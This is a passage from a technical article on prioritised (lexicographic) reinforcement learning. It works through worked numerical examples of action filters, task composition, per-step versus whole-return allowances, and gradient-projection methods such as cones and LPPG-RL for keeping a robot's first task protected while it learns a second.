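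When the two tasks are opposites, the second has no influence if ε = 0 and the values are exact, because all the allowed policies give the same J1 and therefore the same J2. If ε is positive, actions that are worse for the first task give a higher return on the second, so optimising the second task tends to use up the allowance at every step.

### Combining tasks with "and", "or" and "not"

PSQD needs retraining because Q2 contains no information about the obstacle. In *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics*, Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2024) instead train every task with penalties for entering regions that are not its goal. Under certain conditions, they can then combine tasks at run time without further training.

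Leahy and colleagues use the example of a waste truck that visits residential zones, commercial zones and three types of processing plant, but must keep out of residential zones when it carries hazardous waste. They train one policy for reaching each of the five kinds of place and a sixth for avoiding residential zones, then combine them as each trip requires.

Each task has an extended Q-function Q(s, g, a), the value of taking action a in state s if the truck is heading for goal g. For "task A or task B", the method takes the larger of the two values for each goal and action. For "task A and task B", it takes the smaller, so an action with a very low value for either task also has a very low combined value. The truck then picks the action and goal with the highest combined value.

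The sizes of the penalties determine priority. An ordinary step incurs a small penalty, entering an undesired region incurs η times that penalty, and entering a region the truck must avoid incurs η² times that penalty. The multiplier η must be at least the number of steps in the longest detour the truck could need, so that any detour incurs a smaller total penalty than a single violation.

Suppose η is 50, there is no discounting, each step gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the plant gives 10. Crossing a zone gives −5, or −250 if the zone is residential and the task is to avoid residential zones. One route takes 10 ordinary steps and crosses one residential zone. Another takes 30 ordinary steps and crosses two commercial zones.

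| Route | Value for "reach the plant" | Value for "avoid residential" | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the residential zone | 4 | −241 | −241 |
| Through two commercial zones | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The combined policy takes the commercial route. If the truck were carrying ordinary rubbish, the avoidance task would not apply and the policy would take the residential route.

A finite penalty can enforce a strict priority here because Leahy and colleagues assume a deterministic environment, so there are no small probabilities of a violation that a large enough gain could outweigh. The penalty η is also large enough to outweigh the longest detour. Nobody knows η exactly before training. They suggest estimating it or choosing a very large number, but larger penalties make training slower.

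Combining two separately learned avoidance tasks can fail. Leahy and colleagues constructed a grid in which an agent must reach a goal while avoiding regions C and D. From some cells, it can only do this by passing through a third region, E. The policy for avoiding C would go through D, and the policy for avoiding D would go through C, so neither has learned the route through E as its best path. When the method combines them, the agent moves back and forth between two cells for ever, which the researchers call chattering.

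The cause is similar to the illusion of control. The value of a step towards E assumes that the agent will then return to the best path for the task that supplied the value. The other avoidance task rules out that path, and no stored value covers the whole route through E.

One solution is to train a single policy to avoid both C and D, and Leahy and colleagues show that this policy takes the route through E. But this requires knowing in advance which regions the agent may have to avoid together. The alternative is to store extra paths for cases in which the agent may pass through certain regions. In the worst case, each additional goal state doubles the number of stored values. Leahy and colleagues add that chattering is rare in practice and that they chose this grid to produce it.

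Their theorems also assume that every policy is optimal. The tests with neural networks used a grid seen as images and a simulated robot with continuous movement. For the demonstrations, Leahy and colleagues selected the best policies from four training runs and trained the simulated robot for an extra million steps in the environment shown. The demonstrations show that the method can work with learned values, but they don't measure how often it does.

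When movement is continuous, the method also leaves less freedom to pursue the second task than PSQD does. To combine two tasks with "and", it compares the values of each policy's preferred action and takes the action with the lower value. Near an obstacle, that can be the avoidance policy's action, which is selected without regard to the goal. PSQD would use the goal-reaching task to select among all the moves that avoid the obstacle.

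### Weighting policies by their precision

Sometimes nobody can retrain the policy at all, because the data are no longer available or because any change would require a new approval process. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, start from a fixed policy, the "frozen actor", and combine it with another policy trained for a new goal, which they call the prior. The combination is

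π ∝ π_actor^α · π_prior^(1−α),

where α between 0 and 1 is the weight on the actor. If both policies choose actions from bell curves, the result is another bell curve. Its mean is an average of the two means, weighted by α and 1 − α and also by each policy's precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. A policy that spreads its choices widely therefore has little influence.

Suppose the actor steers at 0 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, the prior steers at 10 degrees with a standard deviation of 10, and α = 0.5. The actor's precision is 1 and the prior's is 0.01, so the combination steers at about 0.1 degrees. An additive mix, which averages the two means, steers at 5 degrees.

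When Hossain and colleagues used a randomly initialised prior, the additive mix scored 164, the frozen actor 1,411 and the precision-weighted mix 1,500. These scores are averages over four simulated walking and running environments and three goals, with three random seeds and three runs per seed in each case. They show that a precision-weighted mix can limit the effect of a useless component that would ruin an additive one.

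The frozen actor alone scored 1,411 in this evaluation and 1,507 in a larger one with the same environments and goals. That difference is larger than the one between the actor's 1,411 and the mix's 1,500, so the mix's higher score doesn't show that a random prior improves the actor. The simplest explanation is that the mix behaved almost exactly like the actor.

The method protects the actor less well from other priors. The precision-weighted mix scored 640 when Hossain and colleagues added noise to a trained prior, and 1,110 when they used an undertrained prior. In the larger evaluation, the mix of the actor and the fully trained prior at α = 0.5 scored 1,036, compared with 1,507 for the actor. A random prior was therefore less harmful than a trained one, presumably because the trained prior had enough precision to change the robot's movements.

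Even a small change can lower the score sharply. For one simulated walker whose recordings came partly from an expert, the frozen actor scored 4,920 when the goal was speed, but the mix with α = 0.9 scored 78 because the walker's runs ended early. On recordings of this kind, the mix did significantly worse than the actor in at least eight of nine cases at every α tested.

All these scores measure the return on the new goal, which is a weighted sum of forward speed, control effort and staying upright. None measures the return on a protected first task, so the experiment doesn't test whether the combination preserves that return. Hossain and colleagues describe their method as a safety layer that stays close to an approved policy and don't claim that it enforces a priority between rewards.

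Hossain and colleagues trained their actors by imitating recorded behaviour, so an actor's precision reflects how consistent the recordings were, rather than how much an action matters. If every recorded robot happened to drive down the middle of an empty hall, the actor would be very precise there, although leaving the middle would do no harm. In a maximum-entropy policy, precision tends to reflect how much an action matters. A precision-weighted mix of such policies could come closer to prioritising the first task, because it would follow that task near the wall and the second task in the open.

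## How small losses per step add up

The filter limits the loss in each state, whereas the constraint J1 ≥ J1* − δ limits the loss over a whole run. To get from one to the other, write V1*(s) for the highest first-task return that the robot can achieve from state s. This is also the highest value of Q1* in that state, where the star means that the robot acts as well as possible for the first task from the next step on. If the robot takes action a_t in state s_t, its shortfall is

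V1*(s_t) − Q1*(s_t, a_t),

and Q1*(s_t, a_t) is, on average, the reward for that step plus γV1*(s_{t+1}). Now discount the shortfalls and add them up over the run. Every V1* after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only V1*(s_0) survives. What remains is the best achievable return minus the rewards the robot actually collected:

J1* − J1(π) = the expected value of Σ γ^t × (shortfall at step t).

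This is a form of the performance difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. If the shortfall at each step is at most ε, the loss is at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10, a hundred times ε.

A problem with a single state shows that the loss can be that large. Suppose the robot always stays in the same place and has two moves. For the first task, the harmless move gives a reward of 0, and the other move scrapes the robot's paint and gives −0.1. Q1* is 0 for the harmless move and −0.1 for the scrape, because the robot could stop after one scrape. So scraping passes the test at ε = 0.1. If the second task gives any reward for scraping, the robot scrapes at every step, and its first-task return is −0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10. The filter doesn't account for earlier losses, so it allows a loss of up to ε again at every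 step.

On the slippery floor, where a collision carries a penalty of 10 and γ is 0.9, an allowance of 0.5 limits the loss in J1 to 5. If the goal-reaching task always favours a move with a 5 per cent risk of collision, which the allowance just permits, the robot crashes within 20 moves in 64 per cent of runs, and eventually in all of them if the runs are long enough. The loss in J1 is only about 3.4, because discounting gives late collisions little weight. A small loss in discounted return therefore doesn't mean that the robot rarely crashes.

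### Choosing ε to guarantee δ

To guarantee a total allowance δ, one can set

ε = (1 − γ)δ.

Wray and colleagues built this rule into their planning algorithm, lexicographic value iteration. It works through the tasks in order and computes a table of values for each from known transition probabilities, using only the actions that the higher-priority tasks allow. They proved that the final policy's value for each task is then within δ, in every state, of the best value possible within the limits set by any higher-priority tasks. They describe the rule as a worst-case guarantee, for a robot that gives up as much as it can in every state, and say that one can relax it in practice.

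The state-by-state test is attractive because it takes little computation. On road maps of ten American cities, an algorithm using the test took 1.1 to 4.4 times as long as ordinary value iteration on a weighted sum.

But the rule allows very little loss at each step. The road maps were for a semi-autonomous car, and Wray and colleagues allowed 10 extra seconds of expected travel time so that the car could favour roads where it can drive itself. With γ = 0.99, the rule would allow only 0.1 seconds per intersection. Their model adds 5 seconds for every stretch of road, to account for lights and turning, so a route with one more intersection would usually fail the test even if it took only 5 seconds longer overall. Their example policy takes direct routes when the driver is attentive and self-driving roads when the driver is tired. The order of the tasks also changes between those two cases,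 so the example doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the slack.

Tercan and Prabhu think that slacks satisfying the rule are generally too tight to express what users want. They report that Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015), in *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences*, observed the same problem and concluded that an algorithm that ignores the rule loses the guarantee but can still be useful. Pineda and colleagues also found that the state-by-state test can produce policies arbitrarily worse than the best policy for the whole-return problem.

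The per-step filter can forbid an action that the whole-return constraint permits. Let γ = 0.99 and δ = 1, so that the rule gives ε = 0.01. Suppose the robot can cross a strip of gravel at the start of the run, which reduces its return on the first task by 0.8 once and increases its return on the second by a million. The whole-return constraint permits the crossing because 0.8 is less than 1, but the filter forbids it because 0.8 is more than 0.01. Raising ε to 0.8 would let the robot cross, but would also raise the worst-case loss on the first task to 80.

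### Too loose and too strict at once

An allowance between these extremes can lead to both mistakes. The table compares the gravel and the scraping at ε = 0.5, with δ = 1 and γ = 0.99 as before.

| Behaviour | Largest shortfall in one state | Loss over the run | State-by-state test | Whole-return constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the gravel once | 0.8 | 0.8 | fails | meets it |
| Scrapes at every step | 0.1 | 10 | passes | breaks it |

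For ε above zero, neither condition generally implies the other. Choosing ε by the strict rule makes one imply the other, but not the reverse. The two conditions also treat late and unlikely losses differently. If the robot crosses the gravel at step 100, the loss in J1 is about 0.3 instead of 0.8, and if it does so in only one run in a thousand, the loss is below 0.001. The filter compares the full 0.8 with ε in every case. As in the example of the three routes, this strictness is an advantage if the first task is to avoid hitting people.

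With ε = 0 and exact values, the two conditions agree. The loss is a sum of shortfalls that can't be negative, so it is zero only if every shortfall is zero in the states the robot reaches. (The filter also restricts what the robot would do in states it never reaches, but this doesn't affect either return.)

One can also enforce the whole-return constraint directly, as Pineda and colleagues did by solving the constrained problem for each task in turn. Each problem is a linear program whose unknowns are the expected numbers of times the robot takes each action in each state. Both returns are weighted sums of these numbers, so the constraint is a single linear inequality.

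The drawback is that the linear program covers every state. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (2022), reduced the work by searching only the states that promising policies might reach. (SSPs are stochastic shortest path problems, in which an agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost.) In one set of 30 search-and-rescue problems, each with nearly 90 million states, the full linear program solved none within an hour and 2 GB of memory. The search methods solved between 26 and 28, after generating a few thousand states each. They still need the transition probabilities, which a robot that learns by trial and error doesn't have.

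Miura and colleagues also compared the two kinds of allowance in simulation. In search and rescue, where rescue time ranked above fuel use, the state-by-state method jumped from one trade-off to another as they raised ε, while the whole-return method moved smoothly. On one of three racetracks, the state-by-state method gave up no time to reduce velocity changes and entries into unsafe places, but its results on those two costs were not much worse. On the other tracks the two methods reached similar costs, although the state-by-state results fluctuated more. Part of the difference arises because only the whole-return policies could randomise between actions. These results suggest that the state-by-state method often does reasonably well in practice, despite the gravel example.

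### When the values are wrong

So far the filter has used exact values. Suppose instead that every learned value may be off by up to η in either direction. As on the slippery floor, the errors for two actions can add up, so an allowed action can have a true shortfall of up to ε + 2η. The bound on the whole run becomes

(ε + 2η)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the bound is 0.5/0.01 = 50, compared with 10 for exact values. Reducing ε to zero only lowers it to 40. Even with no deliberate loss, guaranteeing δ = 1 would require values accurate to within 0.005.

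That accuracy is hard to reach because errors in learned values add up over steps, as losses do. A network that overestimates the reward by 0.002 at every step overestimates the return by 0.002/(1 − 0.99) = 0.2. The discount factor can thus multiply a small error per step by 100 twice, first in the value and then in the loss from acting on it.

The loss reaches 50 only if the filter underrates the best action and overrates the chosen one at every step. Random errors would seldom do this, but systematic errors might, for example if the network was never trained on a certain kind of obstacle and the second task keeps sending the robot towards it. η must be at least as large as the error in any state and action the robot may meet, and nobody can check them all for a robot with continuous movements. The formula is therefore more useful for calculating the accuracy a guarantee would require than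 for providing a guarantee.

### What the guarantee covers in PSQD

Rietz and colleagues (2023) use ε both for the nested sets of policies and for the state-by-state test. The two uses agree if J1 is the value of a single decision, as they define it for their method, but not if it is the return over a whole run. With γ = 0.99, a policy that loses up to ε at each step can lose as much as 100ε of its return over the run.

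Three features of PSQD also affect which return the bound protects.

Because its soft values include entropy, the filter can forbid a harmless corridor, as in the earlier example, and can even force the robot to accept a real loss. Suppose a robot with a temperature of 1 and γ = 0.9 must choose between two doors. One leads to a corridor, where it has a single move at each step and loses no reward. The other leads to a hall, where it has five equally good moves at each step, each of which reduces its first-task reward by 1.5. The entropy of five equal choices is ln 5, or about 1.61, so each step in the hall adds about 0.11 to the soft value. The hall's soft value is about 1.1 and the corridor's is 0. With ε = 0.5, the filter forbids the corridor, so the robot has to enter the hall and loses 13.5 in first-task reward.

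In this example the filter correctly protects reward plus entropy, but the designer wanted to protect reward alone. With n actions and temperature α, a soft value can exceed the true value by up to αγ ln n/(1 − γ), which is 14.5 here. Lowering the temperature shrinks this gap. Rietz and colleagues leave α out of their formulas because scaling the rewards has the same effect. Multiplying r1 by ten and keeping the temperature at 1 would therefore make the hall clearly worse. This scaling would also leave fewer near-optimal actions for the second task, unless the designer raised ε in proportion.

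The next complication is that the constraint in the paper uses first-task values under the combined policy. It requires that

max Q1^π(s, ·) − Q1^π(s, a) ≤ ε

for every action a that the combined policy π may take, where Q1^π assumes that the robot will keep following π afterwards. Leaving entropy aside, this version also limits the loss to ε/(1 − γ), provided it holds in every state. Kakade and Langford's lemma shows why if one applies it the other way round: J1* − J1(π) is the discounted sum of the advantages, under π, of the actions that the best first-task policy would take. The constraint means that no single change of action can gain more than ε, so each advantage is at most ε.

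The practical algorithm tests actions with the frozen Q1 instead. The worst-case bound is the same, but the allowed actions can differ. Suppose a gate leads into a yard where the second task rewards the robot for scraping its paint, which loses 0.1 of first-task reward per step for ever. Outside the yard, the robot can continue without losing any. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, entering the yard has a shortfall of zero under the frozen Q1, because Q1 is calculated as if the robot won't scrape its paint once inside. Under the combined policy's own values, the shortfall is 9.9, so the algorithm lets the robot in although the constraint as written would keep it out.

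New experience also can't correct a frozen Q1. If the second task takes the robot to places it rarely visited while learning avoidance, Q1's values there may be poor, and they will stay that way even after a collision during adaptation. Updating Q1 as the combined policy changes would address both problems, but the allowed actions would then depend on the policy, which itself depends on the allowed actions. When Tercan and Prabhu tried to repair an older algorithm, they found that this circularity can cause serious problems.

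### Why thresholded Q-learning fails to reach the goal

The older algorithm is thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, a family that includes the 1998 method with absolute thresholds and Li and Czarnecki's filter with a relative allowance. Tercan and Prabhu point out that it has no convergence guarantee because the Bellman equation does not hold for these problems. In an ordinary decision problem, the equation defines the best value of an action as the immediate reward plus γ times the best value of the next state. This works because the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there.

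When the limit is on the total loss, the best action can depend on how much of the budget is left as well as on the current state. Pineda and colleagues give the example of a driver crossing the country whose employer will refund tolls up to a fixed amount, and who wants the most enjoyable trip within that budget. Two drivers in the same city should take different roads if one has 40 dollars left and the other has 5. A value function that depends only on the city can't represent this. *ACPO* (2023) gives the failure of Bellman's principle as the reason methods based on dynamic programming don't carry over to constrained Markov decision processes, and describes linear programs like Pineda and colleagues' as the alternative.

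Tercan and Prabhu identify a common kind of problem on which thresholded Q-learning fails. The first task rewards the agent only when it reaches a goal, and the second scores the agent's path but gives it no reason to finish. In their small maze, the shortest route takes two moves and crosses a bad tile, while a detour to the right takes four moves and avoids it. The agent should take the detour and then enter the goal.

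Suppose the goal is worth 10 and γ is 0.9. At the start, going straight up has a first-task value of 9 and going right has a value of 7.29, so the filter permits the detour only if ε is at least 1.71. At the end of the detour, the robot is beside the goal, and moving into it is worth 10. Moving the other way, into the edge of the maze, leaves the robot where it is and has a value of 9, which is only 1 less. So any ε that permits the detour also permits bumping into the edge. Neither move touches a bad tile, so the second task doesn't favour either one, and the robot may stay there forever. As in the scraping example, a loss of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the entire reward for reaching the goal.

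An ε can permit the detour and forbid the bumping only if the detour lowers the return by less than one wasted move does, which requires γ + γ² < 1, or γ below about 0.62. Designers usually set γ close to 1, and Tercan and Prabhu treat it as part of the problem definition, so lowering it isn't a very practical fix. Replacing the reward at the goal with a penalty of 1 for every step before it doesn't help either, because without discounting the detour then lowers the return by 2 and each bump lowers it by 1.

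Absolute thresholds fail as well. If the threshold is the full 10, only the final move into the goal reaches it, so everywhere else the robot considers only the first task and drives over the bad tile. If the threshold is 7.29, the robot may take the detour, but it may also bump into the edge, because that move has a value of 9.

This failure depends on which task comes first. In Rietz and colleagues' navigation problem, obstacle avoidance has priority over goal-reaching, so the robot still has an incentive from the second task to reach the goal. Peter Vamplew and colleagues showed in 2011 that thresholded Q-learning fails on another class of problems, in which the agent receives rewards for the first task along the way, because the algorithm ignores rewards already received. That class includes obstacle avoidance if the robot receives a small penalty whenever it comes close to an obstacle.

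Even when the robot does reach the goal, it may be impossible to express a sensible preference with a single ε. Tercan and Prabhu describe a longer maze with four rows of bad tiles. The first and last rows carry a penalty of 5 and the middle two a penalty of 4, and going round any row takes two extra moves. Someone might want the robot to go round the first and last rows and drive through the middle two. With the same numbers as before, the detours have shortfalls of 0.74, 0.91, 1.39 and 1.71, in order. The shortfalls increase because a delay closer to the goal affects a less heavily discounted reward. An ε that permits the last detour therefore permits all four. A whole-return allowance of 1.4 would permit any two detours, which together reduce the return by 1.33, but not three, and the choice of which two could depend on the second task.

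### Attempts at a repair

The robot gets stuck partly because Q1 is based on better behaviour than will follow. Tercan and Prabhu therefore first tried to learn the values from what the robot actually does, replacing the Q-learning update with Sarsa. This had eliminated the illusion of control for Russell and Zimdars, but here the policy oscillated constantly. The convergence proof for Sarsa requires the policy to settle on the action with the highest value, whereas a thresholded policy takes lower-valued actions for the first task when they are better for the second.

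Another attempt gave the second task an allowance too, then used the first task to make the final choice. When the robot is beside the goal, both moves are equally good for the second task, so the first task would break the tie and the robot would enter the goal. But the outcome was very sensitive to the two allowances, which interact in complicated ways. The designer also has to set a limit for a task that previously needed none.

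The third idea, "informed targets", comes close to the constraint in Rietz and colleagues' paper. It updates Q1 using the next action that the second task would choose among the allowed ones, instead of the best action for the first task. This stops the robot from overrating a place where it will then waste time. But suppose bumping into the edge currently passes the test. The update then assumes the robot will keep bumping, so the value of bumping falls until the move no longer passes. Now the update assumes the robot will enter the goal next, so the value rises and the move passes again. Adding a buffer to the test can keep these swings from changing the robot's behaviour, but the final policy depends on the initial values. Tercan and Prabhu worked out this method only for two tasks, and it still can't express the preference in the longer maze.

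Adding the remaining budget to the state restores the Bellman equation. The driver's state is then the city and the money left, so the two drivers with 40 and 5 dollars are in different states and can take different roads. The driver receives a reward only at the end of the trip. This reward is the pleasure of the destination if the tolls stayed within the budget, and a penalty proportional to the overspending if they didn't. This is an ordinary problem with one reward, so the usual convergence proofs apply. Tercan and Prabhu prove that the new reward ranks completed trips in the same order as the original priorities.

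The proof compares individual trips, but a learning agent maximises an average over trips. If the tolls vary by chance, the agent may accept a small risk of overspending for a large enough increase in pleasure, as it would with any finite penalty. Early in learning, before the agent discovers how to stay within the budget, every way of ending the trip brings a penalty, so it may learn to avoid ending the trip at all.

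With several ranked limits, the designer also has to find out which of them the agent can meet together. When the agent fails, it is very hard to tell whether no policy meets the limits or the agent needs more training. Tercan and Prabhu's main proposal therefore adjusts the policy directly, by projecting the gradient for each lower-priority task, without learning an optimal value function.

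## Building the priority into the training update

An action filter restricts what the robot does in each state. One can also train a single policy network on both rewards and apply the priority to each change in the network's parameters, a long list of numbers written θ. For each task, the **gradient** of the return, g1 or g2, is the direction in which a small change in θ raises that return fastest. The training algorithm estimates the gradients from recent runs and repeats the update

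θ ← θ + hd,

where h is the step size and d is the chosen direction. With one task, d is simply that task's gradient. With two, the priority has to determine how g1 and g2 combine.

### A weight that changes during training

The constrained problem is to maximise J2 while keeping J1 at or above J1* − δ. Lagrangian training works with the expression

J2 + λ(J1 − J1* + δ),

where λ is a weight of zero or more. (Here λ multiplies the first task's return, whereas in the earlier weighted sums it multiplied the second's.) The bracket is positive if the policy meets the constraint with room to spare and negative if it breaks it. The algorithm changes θ to raise the expression and λ to lower it. So λ rises for as long as J1 is too low, which gives the first task more weight, and falls again once J1 is above the required level.

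If the robot strays a distance x from the safest line, J1 = 10 − x² and J2 = x. The allowance δ is 0.01. For a given λ, the best x is 1/(2λ). At λ = 1 the robot strays by 0.5 and loses 0.25 on the first task, 25 times the allowance, so λ rises. At λ = 10 it strays by only 0.05 and leaves part of the allowance unused, so λ falls. The solution is λ = 5 and x = 0.1. If someone multiplies r2 by ten, λ has to rise to 50, but x is still 0.1. With a fixed weight of 5, the robot would stray ten times as far.

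The constraint holds only at the end of training, though. λ rises because the policy has broken the constraint, and until λ reaches 5, the best policy for each value of λ breaks it. A larger r2 makes this worse. After the tenfold change, the robot at λ = 1 would stray by 5 and have a J1 of −15. Starting with a large λ helps, but nobody knows beforehand how large it has to be.

The policy may also fail to settle. In the three-route example, A and E tie at λ = 5, so the robot may alternate between driving through the wall and staying far from the goal as λ moves above and below that value.

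### Learning the tasks at different speeds

Nobody knows J1* at the start of training either. The policy-based algorithm of Skalse and colleagues replaces it with k1, the first-task return at which training levels off. One could finish the first task, fix k1 and only then begin the second. Their algorithm trains both at once, at different speeds. With two tasks, its updates amount to

θ ← θ + β1·g1 + β2·(g2 + λg1)

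λ ← max(0, λ + η(k1 − τ − J1)),

where β1, β2 and η are learning rates and τ is a small tolerance. All the rates shrink over time, and β2 shrinks faster than β1, so the first task can settle before the second has changed the policy much.

The tolerance τ must be positive so that some policy can do better than the constraint requires. With no tolerance, the robot in the example would have to reach x = 0, but 1/(2λ) is never zero, so λ would rise forever. Skalse and colleagues shrink τ towards zero during training because they want strict lexicographic order.

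Even with τ held at δ, the algorithm would not use a total allowance, because the update also contains β1·g1, which keeps raising J1 whatever the value of λ. If β1 shrinks as 1/t^0.6 and β2 as 1/t^0.9, where t counts the updates, g1 has at least 63 times the weight of g2 after a million updates. The ratio keeps growing, so in the long run the second task can only decide between policies with equal return on the first.

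Skalse and colleagues prove that if the single-task algorithm their method builds on finds a local optimum, their method finds a local lexicographic optimum, up to an error that depends on what the networks can represent. The same holds for global optima. For advantage actor-critic (A2C), a basic policy-gradient algorithm, they prove a local result that covers finite problems with simple value estimates. For proximal policy optimisation (PPO), they prove a global result with an error that goes to zero only as the networks become infinitely wide.

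If training on avoidance settles on a local optimum, the algorithm protects only the return from that optimum. For example, if the policy learns to use the narrow gap in the wall instead of the wide one, k1 is the return it gets while scraping the sides.

In one of their experiments, a cart had to balance a pole, but staying inside a safe region took priority over keeping the pole high. Over ten runs each, the lexicographic versions of A2C and PPO learned quite safe policies but earned less reward than the researchers' own filter-based algorithm and two methods with fixed limits on cost. A cart can earn a high reward in this task without leaving the safe region, so putting safety first did not require earning less.

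The algorithms ranked differently on a grid with unsafe squares, where one move in ten was random. The filter-based algorithm was the safest but mostly stayed near the start and earned nothing. The two policy-based versions were about as safe as two of the methods with fixed limits and earned more than either. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms do not guarantee safety during training and only aim for a safe policy by the end of it.

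### Removing the conflict from a gradient

Gradient projection does without the weight λ. A small step in direction d changes J1 at the rate g1·d, the dot product of the two. If g1·g2 is zero or positive, following g2 doesn't lower J1 to a first approximation, so the algorithm can use g2 as it is. If g1·g2 is negative, the algorithm removes the part of g2 that points against g1:

d = g2 − (g1·g2 / |g1|²) g1.

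Suppose a network has two parameters, with g1 = (1, 0) and g2 = (−1, 1). Then g1·g2 = −1 and |g1|² = 1, so d = (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1). Following g2 would raise J2 at a rate of 2 but lower J1 at a rate of 1, whereas following d raises J2 at a rate of 1 and leaves J1 unchanged. Multiplying r2 by ten changes d to (0, 10), which still has no first-order effect on J1. Adding the two gradients instead would give (−9, 10), which lowers J1.

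Gradient projection resembles the projector in null-space control, but it acts on a network's parameters and removes only the effects that harm the first task. The null-space projector removes helpful effects too. Gradient projection permits any direction d with g1·d ≥ 0, and these directions form a half-space.

Tercan and Prabhu describe an earlier method, by Uchibe and Doya (2008), that used half-spaces in reinforcement learning. When no direction satisfied every constraint, the method dropped the most violated ones regardless of their importance, so it didn't enforce a ranking.

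### Cones instead of half-spaces

The half-space is safe only for infinitely small steps. Suppose J1 = 10 − x² − y², where x and y are the two parameters, and the policy is at (−0.5, 0). There g1 is (1, 0), as before, and J1 is 9.75. A step of size 0.1 along (0, 1) leads to (−0.5, 0.1), where J1 is 9.74. J1 falls for the same reason that the robot left its circle when it moved along the tangent.

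Tercan and Prabhu therefore require d to point slightly towards g1, with an angle of at most 90° − Δ between them. The permitted directions form a cone around g1, which becomes the half-space again when Δ = 0. With Δ = 10°, the vector in the cone closest to g2 is about (0.14, 0.80). A step of 0.1 now raises J1 slightly, to 9.758, while J2 improves at a rate of 0.66 instead of 1.

They prove that J1 doesn't fall if the step size is at most

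2|g1| sin Δ / (L|g2| sin(Δ + φ)),

where φ is the angle between the gradients and L limits how sharply the returns curve. In the example L = 2 and φ = 135°, so the limit is 0.21. With a half-space it is zero. The proof assumes exact gradients and concave returns, which have no separate local peaks. A neural network trained on a limited number of runs generally has neither. The limit also shrinks with |g1|, so steps must become smaller as the first task approaches its best return.

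Their algorithm follows g1 until J1 reaches a threshold, then follows g2 as far as the cone allows. For prioritised composition, the threshold would be J1* − δ. An optional rule applies the cone only when J1 is close to the threshold or below it, so that any surplus return on the first task can be given up to improve the second. In a test on two simple functions, with a threshold of −0.5 for the first, this rule lowered the first function's final value from −0.450 to −0.496 and raised the second's from −0.580 to −0.554. The path was less smooth, because the algorithm sometimes lowered the first function too far and then had to raise it again.

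Tercan and Prabhu then trained agents on two mazes of the kinds that thresholded Q-learning fails on. When avoiding bad tiles ranked above finishing quickly, seven of ten training runs found a policy with a 90 per cent success rate. When reaching the goal ranked above avoiding bad tiles, four of ten did. Projection can therefore solve these problems, but not reliably. In another test, an agent had to find a fruit with the right mix of six nutrients at the end of a branching path. Half-spaces failed, and cones worked only with a suitable Δ. Tercan and Prabhu used a basic training algorithm, and they expect that a more stable one would make the choice of Δ matter less.

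### Choosing at random how many tasks to train

Someone has to choose the thresholds that determine when the algorithm moves on to the next task. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a random choice. With M ranked tasks, each update draws a number N from 1 to M. The algorithm then looks for the direction closest to the gradient of task N among those that, to a first approximation, don't lower the return on any of the first N tasks. With two tasks, about half of the updates follow g1 and the rest follow the projected g2. If the tasks conflict so completely that only d = 0 meets this condition, the algorithm reduces N by one and tries again.

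The updates with N = 1 are necessary because projection might not improve the first task at all. In the example with d = (0, 1), J1 does not change, even if it is far below J1*.

With three or more tasks, one subtraction may not be enough. Suppose g1 = (1, 1), g2 = (1, 0) and g3 = (−2, 1). Projecting g3 onto the first half-space gives (−1.5, 1.5), and projecting that onto the second gives (0, 1.5). This satisfies both constraints, but (0, 1) also does and is closer to g3. Qiu and colleagues use Dykstra's projection algorithm, which records the change each projection makes and undoes it before projecting onto the same half-space again. Here it reaches (0, 1) in the second round.

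With one goal and two higher-ranked constraints, Dykstra's algorithm found the direction in 0.93 milliseconds, compared with 18 to 27 milliseconds for three general-purpose solvers. Its advantage was almost gone at 50 goals, and at 100 goals it took 2.98 seconds, slightly longer than the fastest solver's 2.91. For two tasks, the formula gives the direction without Dykstra's algorithm or a solver.

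### Driving to one goal or two

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on a square map with an obstacle between the start and the goals. The tasks, in order of priority, were staying on the map, avoiding the obstacle, and reaching one or two goals. They compared the method with Tercan and Prabhu's cones, with Skalse and colleagues' lexicographic PPO, and with a version of their own method without the random choice of N. The table gives the average returns that Qiu and colleagues report over ten random seeds after a million training steps. An asterisk marks a task they count as failed.

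| Test and method | Stay on map | Avoid obstacle | Higher-ranked goal | Lower-ranked goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal: cones | 100 | −19* | 714 | – |
| One goal: lexicographic PPO | 100 | −20* | 740 | – |
| One goal: LPPG without random N | 100 | −12* | 704 | – |
| One goal: LPPG | 98 | 0 | 427 | – |
| Two goals: cones | 98 | 0 | 631 | 246* |
| Two goals: lexicographic PPO | 100 | −10* | 753 | 382* |
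| Two goals: LPPG without random N | 98 | 0 | 199* | 604 |
| Two goals: LPPG | 96 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

When they swapped the ranking of the two goals, each method failed the same ranks as before, and LPPG again completed all four tasks.

With one goal, only LPPG learned to avoid the obstacle, and its lower return on the goal is expected when avoidance has priority. With two goals, the cones did at least as well as LPPG on each of the three highest-ranked tasks, in both orders, and failed only the lowest. Under a strict ranking, the cones are therefore preferable here, although the differences on the higher-ranked goal are small compared with the variation between runs. Qiu and colleagues attribute the cones' failures to the difficulty of choosing thresholds, so better thresholds might have helped.

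Applied strictly, the ranking would also place the robots that drove through the obstacle in the one-goal test above LPPG, because they scored 100 for staying on the map and LPPG scored 98. Qiu and colleagues attribute the two-point shortfall to leftover exploration noise. Comparing policies therefore requires an allowance even if the algorithm that produced them has none.

Qiu and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid for seven million steps, ranking staying upright above moving forward and saving energy. LPPG achieved a forward return of 108, against 62 for PPO trained on the usual weighted sum, and an energy cost of 16, against 27. But its return for staying upright was 543, against 571 for PPO, which they explain by random selection devoting only part of the training to that task. The difference is within the variation between the five seeds, but there is no evidence that the ranking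 helped the top task. The experiment also lacks a policy trained only to stay upright, which would give an estimate of J1*.

### What projection can guarantee

For one step, Qiu and colleagues derive the bound

change in J1 ≥ h(g1·d) − (L/2)h²|d|².

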